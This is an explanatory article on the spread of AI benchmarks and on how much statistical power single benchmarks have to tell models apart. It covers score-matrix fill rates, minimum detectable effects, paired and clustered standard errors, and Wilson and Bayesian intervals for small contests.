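# Benchmark proliferation and statistical power in comparing AI systems

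## What are benchmarks, and what is statistical power?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the test as its shared standard. Items range from exam questions to programming jobs that take hours for an AI agent, which is a model that works through many steps with software tools.

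Benchmarks also influence the field they measure. In 2012 a neural network beat all other algorithms on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Companies now market new models by their scores, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

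Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. It is a concept from experimental design, and it applies to benchmarks because a benchmark run is an experiment. A model answers a limited number of items, and people draw conclusions about how it would do on other items.

### From a model's answers to a published score

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Larch and wants a score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions with four answer choices each. Each question is one item. A program called a harness puts the first question into a template with instructions on how to answer and sends the text to Larch. Larch writes out its reasoning and ends with a letter. The harness searches the reply for that letter, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. After all 198 items, Larch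 has 150 right answers, and its score is the average, 75.8%. The company publishes the score in its launch announcement, and from there it reaches a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score.

Each of these steps involves choices that the final score doesn't show. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, lists four public code libraries for GPQA Diamond, each with its own template. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was too small to distinguish from chance, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

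Agents add a larger source of variation, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, because some hosts cut replies short and a harness may mark a truncated reply as wrong.

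### Sampling error, false alarms and missed differences

People mostly want to know how well Larch handles questions of this kind in general, not just those 198. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction in its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" is the estimate for the broader population.

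Sampling error is the gap between a system's score on a benchmark and the score it would get on the full pool of possible questions, when that gap comes from chance in which questions were drawn. The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For Larch it is about 3 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 82%. The standard error covers only chance, so it does not account for bias from a lopsided choice of questions.

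Suppose Ana can answer 80% of the questions in a very large question bank, and Ben can answer 70%. Each gets 20 questions at random. On average, Ana will get 16 right and Ben 14, but Ana will score higher only 71% of the time. They will tie 11% of the time, and Ben will score higher 18% of the time.

Their teacher sees only the scores and needs a rule for when to call one student better. A false positive occurs when the rule finds a difference between two equal students. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, and call a result that passes such a test "statistically significant". For two equal students who each know about three quarters of the bank, the teacher stays under 5% by ignoring every gap smaller than six questions. But this rule also misses some real differences, which are called false negatives. Ana leads Ben by six or more only about one time in ten, so the test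 has a power of 10% to detect the real difference between them. With 300 questions each, and the same tolerance for false positives, power would rise to about 80%, the level most researchers treat as adequate.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In this example, it is about 10 percentage points with 300 questions. With 20 questions, it is more than 30 points, because even a student who never made a mistake would beat Ben by the required six questions only 58% of the time.

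When a test has low power, its significant results also tend to exaggerate the true difference. The teacher detects Ana's lead only when the measured gap is at least six questions out of 20, or 30 percentage points, which is at least three times the true gap. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, using two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 raters detects the preference more than 80% of the time and a sample of 25 about 30% of the time, and the significant results from the smaller samples overstate it more. If researchers publish only their significant results, the published differences will tend to be too large.

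Miller uses two fictional models to show how easily a table of scores misleads. Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Although Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, only Galleon's win, the smallest, is distinguishable from chance. MATH has 5,000 items in this example, and HumanEval has 164. MGSM has 2,500, but these are 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too.

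### Five counts that can be too small

"Too little data" can mean that any of at least five counts is too small, and each shortage makes a different conclusion unreliable. The fourth count depends on what a construct is, namely the ability or property that a benchmark is meant to measure, such as scientific reasoning or harmlessness.

| Count | Question that it limits |
|---|---|
| Items per benchmark | Is Larch better than its rival at questions of this kind, or did the sample happen to suit it? |
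| Runs per item | Would Larch get the same score if the company ran the test again? |
| Models per benchmark | Does the benchmark separate strong models from weak ones, and does it rank them as other benchmarks do? |
| Benchmarks per construct | Does a high score reflect the ability itself, or only this one way of testing it? |
| Independent parties per result | Does the score describe Larch, or one team's set-up, mistakes and interests? |

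People often confuse items with runs, because more of either makes a score steadier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from sampling questions from the noise from generating a new answer to the same question. Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, but adding runs reduces only the second. In a worked example from Miller with 198 questions, generating ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because there are still only 198 questions. Runs matter most to someone who cares about one fixed set of tasks. For that case, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes nine runs of each agent, at 80% power and a typical level of variation.

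The number of models tested on a benchmark limits what anyone can conclude about the benchmark itself. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each pair of benchmarks had to have at least five models in common. With only five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 fails the usual significance test, and only perfect agreement passes. New benchmarks often start with fewer models than that. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that 39.5% of the coding benchmarks from 2024 had results for fewer than five language models.

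Testing the same construct with a second, differently built benchmark can expose errors that more data from the first would not. Eriksson and colleagues retell a case from medicine in which an image classifier identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images that contained drains. More X-rays from the same collection, or more runs, would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy. Using several benchmarks has a drawback, however. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites Koch and colleagues, who argue that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to fit its quirks, while several coexisting ones let researchers pick those on which their own model does best.

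Independent parties matter because the people who build a model usually publish its scores as well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness, write in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that developers in effect "grade their own homework". Scores can mislead even without dishonesty. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they measured 56.7% for the model Mixtral-8x7B with one common prompt style and 81.3% with another. For an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, the second style lowered the score from 38.0% to 26.6%. A team that used only one style could repeat its test a hundred times without noticing the effect of prompt style. On GPQA Diamond, however, Epoch AI finds that developers' published scores match independent runs.

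Adding more of one thing, such as test items, rarely makes up for having too few of another, such as judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks on which a language model acts as judge and rates each answer on a numerical scale. A judge may favour certain models on every item, so adding items does not average out the bias. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, with current models as judges, the reliability of a single judge's scores levels off at 0.798 on a scale from 0 to 1, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8, however many items are added. Using five judges is enough to reach 0.8. Changing the scoring rule also works. When the judge picked the better of two answers instead of rating each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

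### What the worry about proliferation is

The existence of many benchmarks does not make each one statistically weak. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions regardless of how many other benchmarks exist, so adding a new one does not change the power of a comparison between two models on it. If proliferation does harm, it does so by spreading a limited budget across many benchmarks and by leaving models with few tests in common.

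The budget consists of money, model runs and expert attention. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, which would also pay for running the nine models once on 72 benchmarks of the same average price. Expert attention is limited too, because time used to get one benchmark right is not available for checking another. Biderman and colleagues report that every benchmark has oddities that an implementer must find: one ARC question has five answer choices where nearly all the others have four, and results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differ by several points between two defensible ways of averaging its subjects.

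Adding items or runs cannot fix a shortage of shared tests. If Larch has scores on three benchmarks and its rival has scores on three others, the two cannot be compared directly, however precise all six scores are. Such gaps are common. The pool of published scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 181 models and 304 benchmarks but fills less than 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and *vla-eval* (2026) found that 81% of more than 509 robot-control models had results on a single benchmark. The gaps are also hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no GPQA Diamond score, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

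How much harm follows depends on two things that the number of benchmarks does not show: whether the money and hours would otherwise have gone to older tests, and how far benchmarks agree. A benchmark that a new group builds with new funds takes nothing from older tests, and some of those are no longer worth the spending because they are saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. Others never addressed the question at hand. For example, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes whether AI can improve at a task through repeated attempts, which a one-off exam cannot show. As for agreement, if the ranking on one test largely predicts the ranking on the next, two models that share few tests can still be compared through the rest. If each benchmark measures something different, every missing score is a loss of information.

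## How many benchmarks are there, and how many models take each one?

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI benchmarks. One large collection of published scores, which two Microsoft researchers updated in August 2026, covers 712 benchmarks and 283 models, with scores for about 12 models per benchmark on average. Other counts differ widely, mostly because the research teams used different sources. Some used academic papers, some used companies' launch announcements, and the Microsoft team combined many public sources.

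### Academic papers up to 2022

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) counted 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing in a July 2022 copy of Papers With Code, then the largest public database of AI benchmark results. Every benchmark in their count had at least one result, but only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more different dates. The number of dates can be smaller than the number of models, because researchers who introduce a benchmark may test a dozen models on it at once. A benchmark with a single date can therefore have several scores but no later results.

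Some of this apparent neglect probably reflects results that nobody entered in the database. To estimate how many were missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a random 365. Fourteen of those papers reported a new record. From this they estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all record-setting results. With only fourteen such papers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

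Dataset use was also very uneven. Across the whole database, the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In vision, the top 5% matched the other 95%. Older datasets have had more time to be used, which exaggerates the unevenness. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision matched the rest.

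Koch and colleagues studied the origin of popular datasets in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). According to Ott and colleagues' summary, a few high-profile organisations introduced a large fraction of the widely used datasets, and this concentration grew over time. Language processing was an exception, because its researchers introduced and used new, task-specific benchmarks more than average. *DataFinder* (2023) used simple rules to tag the datasets in thousands of papers and found that dataset use was strongly concentrated in every field it covered. Among papers that used any public dataset, more than half used at least one of their field's five most popular. Nearly half of the tagged robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset of recordings from a car's cameras and other sensors.

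### What developers announced in 2025

Since then, companies' launch announcements have largely replaced academic papers as the place where people learn how good a new model is. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the main announcement for each of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They chose the developers by their standing on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and their inclusion in Stanford University's list of notable models. They counted a benchmark only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure, according to the page for their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*.

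The announcements contained 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. About 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more of the 11 developers.

The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 announcements rather than 139, probably because Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as one release. Two of those 94 announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

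The study covers only the benchmark results that developers chose to advertise. Baack and colleagues left out technical papers and model cards, which describe models in more detail. A company may have run AIME 2025 and reported the score only in those documents, or not at all. The figures therefore understate how much testing takes place, but they show which results a reader of the announcements could compare.

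### How a few benchmarks can dominate while most go unused

Benchmark use is very lopsided, with researchers crowding onto a few datasets while most benchmarks have hardly any users. Which of these facts a study emphasises depends on whether it counts scores or benchmarks. Imagine ten models and ten benchmarks. All ten models take the first benchmark, five take the second, and each of the remaining eight has a score from just one model, which makes 23 scores in total. In this example, 80% of the benchmarks have a single score, and 65% of the scores come from just two benchmarks.

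The imbalance probably arises partly because a score is most useful when rivals have scores on the same test. This gives developers a reason to pick popular benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks more popular still. Ott and colleagues looked for other reasons by comparing 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. The median was 14 papers for the popular datasets and two for the unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Popular datasets also tended to serve more kinds of task. With only 40 datasets, the comparison cannot show which of these features, if any, caused the popularity.

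### The 2026 score matrix and its fill rate

A score matrix is a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and published scores in the cells. Its fill rate is the share of cells that hold a score. Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft built a large score matrix for *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, which uses it to predict missing scores.

The researchers started with a few well-known models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected the scores from each model's official documents. These documents usually compare the new model with some rivals, so the researchers added each rival to the list and went through its documents too, until they found no new models. They then filled gaps from a fixed list of public leaderboards. When sources disagreed, they gave launch announcements the highest priority and leaderboards the lowest. This procedure is good at finding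 models that other developers consider worth mentioning, but it will tend to miss obscure models and benchmarks that appear only in academic papers.

By May 2026 the table had 188 models, 316 benchmarks and 4,493 scores, which is a fill rate of 7.6%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then merged near-duplicates, such as the same model at two settings, and removed models and benchmarks with too few scores. They required at least 15 benchmarks per model and eight models per benchmark. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, and the fill rate tripled to 23.3%. Other thresholds would have given very different rates:

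| Minimum benchmarks per model | Minimum models per benchmark | Models left | Benchmarks left | Scores left | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 10 | 16 | 112 | 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

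The last row is empty because each removal can trigger another. Dropping a benchmark takes one score away from every model that took it, which may leave some of those models with fewer than 20. Dropping those models then takes scores away from other benchmarks. The researchers repeat this until every remaining model and benchmark meets the minimum, and at these thresholds none are left.

The filter mostly removes empty cells. After duplicates were merged, the part that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept had 20% of the cells but 62% of the scores. The part they discarded was less than 4% full, and much of it consists of benchmarks that hardly anyone reports. The dataset's public page, *benchpress score matrix*, lists the model card of a single ByteDance model, Seed 2.0 Pro, as the source for at least 15 benchmarks. The filter removed all 15.

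### Why no single fill rate is the true one

A table's fill rate depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Adding a benchmark with a single score to the unfiltered table adds 188 cells and fills only one of them, which lowers the fill rate even though no information is lost.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their collection in August 2026 to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The fill rate fell from 7.6% to 4.3% unfiltered, and from 23.3% to 15.0% with the same filter as before. The average number of scores per model rose from about 24 to about 31, but the fill rate still fell because the number of benchmarks more than doubled in about three months. Some of that growth may come from more thorough searching rather than from new benchmarks.

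Filling every cell would not be a sensible goal either. Some cells could never hold a meaningful score, such as those pairing a text-only model with a test of image understanding. Others pair an outdated model with a much newer benchmark, and few people would pay to fill them.

The number of models that have taken the same tests is more useful for direct comparisons. Although the filtered matrix from May is nearly a quarter full, the largest group with scores on the same four benchmarks has only 42 models. For seven benchmarks the largest group has 11 models, and for 13 it has six.

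### Why the gaps are not random

The missing scores are not scattered at random, so the published ones can't be treated as a fair sample of all the scores that models could have got. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, and that developers report newer models on different sets of benchmarks than older ones. Five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek) also account for 63 of the 84 models in their filtered matrix.

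The gaps also vary with the developer's region and whether the model is open or closed. In the study by Baack and colleagues, GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers and the eighth most popular among Chinese ones. MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 14th among closed ones.

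Selective reporting is harder to see. Suppose the company behind Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, tests it on ten benchmarks and publishes only its six best results. The average of the published scores will be higher than the average of all ten. No one knows how often developers do this, because the evidence would be in results they did not publish.

The risk depends partly on who publishes the scores, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gives two figures for this that conflict if read literally. Roughly half of the scores come from a source other than the model's developer, according to its description of the data collection, but a chart caption puts the share from "the model provider's own materials" at roughly four in five.

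The two figures would be consistent if the second covered documents from any developer, including tables in which one company reports a rival's score. In that case, about half of the scores would be developers' results for their own models, about 30% developers' figures for rival models, and about 20% results from leaderboards and other third parties. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not say whether they meant this. The public dataset gives a source link for every score, so anyone could check by counting. Until someone does, we can say only that between half and four fifths of the scores come from the model's own developer. Even a score in a rival's table may not be an independent measurement, because the rival may have copied it from the original announcement.

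### Why new benchmarks keep appearing

One reason people create new benchmarks is that older ones become saturated. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores, from 654 benchmarks, by shape, and found that about 35% rose early and then flattened. A flat line can mean that models reached the ceiling, that progress stalled, or that researchers lost interest. In each case, people who want to measure further progress will look for another test.

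When new benchmarks replace old ones, the total number grows faster than the number in use. The database that Ott and colleagues studied had 1,318 language benchmarks and 2,447 vision benchmarks. In 2020, the busiest year, only 432 of the language benchmarks and 1,100 of the vision benchmarks received any new result. Turnover was also quick in the 2025 announcements, where 71.9% of the benchmarks were from the previous three years.

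New abilities create demand for new tests. Baack and colleagues found 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, in which a model has to work out and carry out the steps towards a goal, and all 12 dated from 2025. In mathematics, by contrast, 14 of the benchmarks were from 2024 and eight from 2025. Some needs have gone unmet even with thousands of benchmarks available. In an earlier study, Ott's group compared medical benchmarks with the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to take over, and found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent tasks, such as help with documentation.

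Another reason is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, so the model may answer correctly from memory. One remedy is to use questions newer than the model, which mathematics competitions supply every year, but this adds benchmarks quickly. The matrix from Zeng and Papailiopoulos lists three editions of the student competition HMMT, from February 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, as separate benchmarks of 30, 30 and 33 problems. Each new edition starts without any scores, and older models may never be tested on it.

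Academic career incentives probably play a part too, although the evidence is indirect. A new benchmark can earn its creators a publication even if nobody else uses it. Of the 40 datasets that Ott and colleagues compared for popularity, 36 had a peer-reviewed paper, so at least 16 of the 20 little-used ones did. This shows that researchers can publish benchmarks that few people use, but not how many they would have built without that incentive.

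Developers increasingly write their own tests. In the 2025 announcements, Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and used on its own models. More than half were from 2025, and OpenAI alone had used ten of its own. A company may write its own test because no public one covers what its product does, or because it prefers a test on which its product does well. Baack and colleagues argue that benchmarks are now as much marketing tools as scientific ones.

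Some of these tests are private. The *benchpress score matrix* includes an internal OpenAI benchmark for software engineering and another for investment banking. Outsiders cannot run them, so rival models will have scores only if OpenAI tests them. The filter removed both but kept a third internal OpenAI benchmark, on following instructions. The filter requires scores from eight models, and the matrix contains 20 OpenAI models, so a benchmark can pass without any scores from other companies' models.

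## How large must a difference be before one benchmark can detect it?

On a benchmark of about 200 items, two strong models must differ by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points before one run of each will reliably show which is better. Detecting a 3-point difference takes more than a thousand items. Calculating these figures requires only the number of items, the two scores and, ideally, how often the two models get different results on the same item.

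### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Take a model that can answer a share p of all possible questions. On one random question it scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average squared distance between that result and p, which statisticians call the variance, works out at p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is its square root:

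standard error of one score = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 198 items, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for a model scoring 80% and 2.7 for one scoring 83%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many items.

Call these two models Rowan (80%) and Cedar (83%). If each answers its own random set of 198 questions, the luck in one score has nothing to do with the luck in the other, and the variances add up:

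standard error of an unpaired difference = √( SE(Cedar)² + SE(Rowan)² )

The result is 3.9 points, which is more than the true gap between them.

Usually both models answer the same items, which allows a paired comparison. For each item, write +1 if only Cedar is right, −1 if only Rowan is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the gap between the models, δ. If the models get different results on a share d of the items, then:

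standard error of a paired difference = √( (d − δ²) / n )

If Cedar and Rowan differ on 15% of items, pairing their results by item reduces the standard error from 3.9 to 2.7 points. Pairing helps because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference. The gain depends on the models tending to miss the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 30% of items, and the paired standard error would also be 3.9 points.

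The 15% is a reasonable assumption. Card and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers of ten models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that was popular around 2020. The formula predicts that two models scoring 80% and 83% will get different results on about 14% of items. Miller recommends the paired test whenever it is practical, since it adds precision without requiring more items. But it requires each model's result on every item, so anyone who has only two published averages can only use the unpaired test.

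### The minimum detectable effect

Under the usual 5% rule, a test reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two numbers gives:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

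The same relation, turned round, gives the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ:

number of items ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance per item, which is d − δ² in a paired comparison and the sum of p(1 − p) over the two models in an unpaired one. The table applies these formulas to models with the same variance as Cedar and Rowan.

| Items | Detectable difference, unpaired | Detectable difference, paired |
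|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 10.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,300 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 (MATH) | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

Detecting the actual 3-point gap between Cedar and Rowan would take about 1,300 items with a paired test and about 2,600 with an unpaired one. With 198 items, the paired test has only about 19% power.

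The power is so low because Cedar's expected lead is too small to be significant. On 198 items, the two models would get different results on about 30, of which Cedar would win 18 and Rowan 12 on average. The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, ignores items on which the models did equally well. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which here gives 6²/30, or 1.2. The result must exceed 3.84 to be significant. Cedar would need to win at least 21 to 9, a lead of 6 points, which is about twice its true lead.

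Card and colleagues simulated a similar case, with a test of 500 items and a new model that is 2 points better than the old one and agrees with it on 90% of items. They generated many sets of results under these assumptions and ran McNemar's test on each. The test found a significant difference in about 25% of them (its power), and those significant results overstated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. When power is very low, some significant results favour the weaker model. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80%. The original 500 items would have been enough if the gap had been 4 points, or if the models had agreed on 97.5% of items.

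How often two models agree therefore matters almost as much as the number of items. If Cedar and Rowan differed on only 5% of items, as two versions of the same model might, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 430 items instead of 1,300. A benchmark's minimum detectable effect depends on which models are being compared.

Card and colleagues also estimated how well past research met these requirements, using 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE's accuracy-based tests, from 14 papers. On MRPC, a 1,725-item test of whether systems can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, below the estimated minimum detectable effect of 1.62. On QQP, a similar test with 390,965 items, the average improvement was 0.36 points, above the estimated minimum of 0.11. Overall, they estimated that 46% of the claims came from comparisons with adequate power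 and that 51% would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

Human raters add more noise to comparisons of models' outputs. In studies at a leading language-processing conference in 2019, the most common design had three people rate each of 100 texts. This design has adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, given the variation between raters that Card and colleagues found in most of their datasets.

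### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas so far assume that every item is an independent draw, which is not true of MGSM's translated problems or of a reading test with many questions about one passage. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies the two items' distances from the average score. If the model tends to succeed or fail on both together, most of these products are positive, and adding them to the variance makes the standard error larger:

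clustered variance = simple variance + (sum of products within groups) / n²

Each group counts as a single item if the items within it always have the same result, and the correction is zero if their results are unrelated.

Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the benchmark was only as precise as a test with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, the standard error almost doubled. On RACE-H, a school reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose by only 10%. A benchmark's total number of questions can thus overstate its precision by a little or a lot, and item-level results are needed to measure how much.

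Repeated answers reduce a different part of the noise. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

variance = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Miller illustrates the formula with questions on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

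This formula applies to both models in the 198-question comparison, where taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With one answer per question, the variance between answers contributes 1/6 per model, or 1/3 in total. With ten, it contributes 1/30 in total. Miller puts the remaining term, for differences between questions, at 1/9, but this is a small arithmetic slip, because the stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. With the corrected value, the detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, a similar improvement. The correction also lowers Miller's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from 969 to about 730. That estimate leaves out the variance between answers, however, so the resulting advice to give new benchmarks at least 1,000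 questions is still sensible.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which removes the variation between answers by making the model always give its most likely one. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time. At temperature zero it will always be right, and on a question where it was right 40% of the time it will always be wrong. This moves the randomness from the answers to the choice of questions, where repeated runs cannot reduce it. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. When a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, a better method is to use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score.

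### Contests and other small benchmarks

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. For Cedar and Rowan, the formulas above give a minimum detectable effect of 28 points unpaired and 20 points paired. Neither figure makes sense, because Rowan is at 80%, so no model can be 28 points better, and two models that differ on 15% of problems can't be 20 points apart. Detecting their 3-point gap would take 1,300 problems, about 43 times as many as AIME 2025 has.

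The formulas become inaccurate because they approximate chance variation in a score with a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies only when there are many items. Suppose Cedar and Rowan get different results on four of the 30 problems and Cedar wins all four. McNemar's test gives 4²/4, or 4, which exceeds the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. But if the models were equally good, each of the four problems would be like a coin toss, and one model would win all four 12.5% of the time, far above the intended false-positive rate of 5%.

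The exact version of the test calculates these coin-toss probabilities directly. Five wins to none are still not enough, because five coins all land the same way one time in 16. Six to none are enough, because six coins do so only one time in 32. A model that solves 24 of the 30 problems can therefore lose significantly only to a model with a perfect score, and no model can significantly beat one that solves 25 or more. On a benchmark of any length, if each model is run once, the test can't show that another model is better than one that misses five items or fewer. A model reaches that limit at 83% on 30 problems and at 97.5% on 198.

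Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation usually used to calculate error bars for benchmark scores. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 items, from models whose true accuracy they had set, and checked how often different kinds of interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

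They recommend two replacements for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it works out the noise separately for each candidate accuracy. The usual method instead takes the noise from the observed score, which is why it finds no uncertainty at all after a perfect result. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the numbers of right and wrong answers. For a contest with 30 problems, the usual method and the Wilson method give these 95% intervals:

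| Problems solved | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The Bayesian interval after a perfect score is almost the same as Wilson's, from 88.8% to 99.9%.

Standard software lacks good small-sample methods for comparing two models or for analysing benchmarks with grouped questions. Bowyer and colleagues provide Bayesian methods for these cases. The methods simulate many possible pairs of true accuracies and give more weight to those that fit the results. With grouped questions, only the intervals from a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than the other, which most readers want to know and a significance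 test doesn't provide.

Bowyer and colleagues tested critics' objection that Bayesian results depend on the starting assumption. They simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, while the Bayesian method still assumed that all accuracies were equally likely. Its coverage was generally at least as good as that of the usual method.

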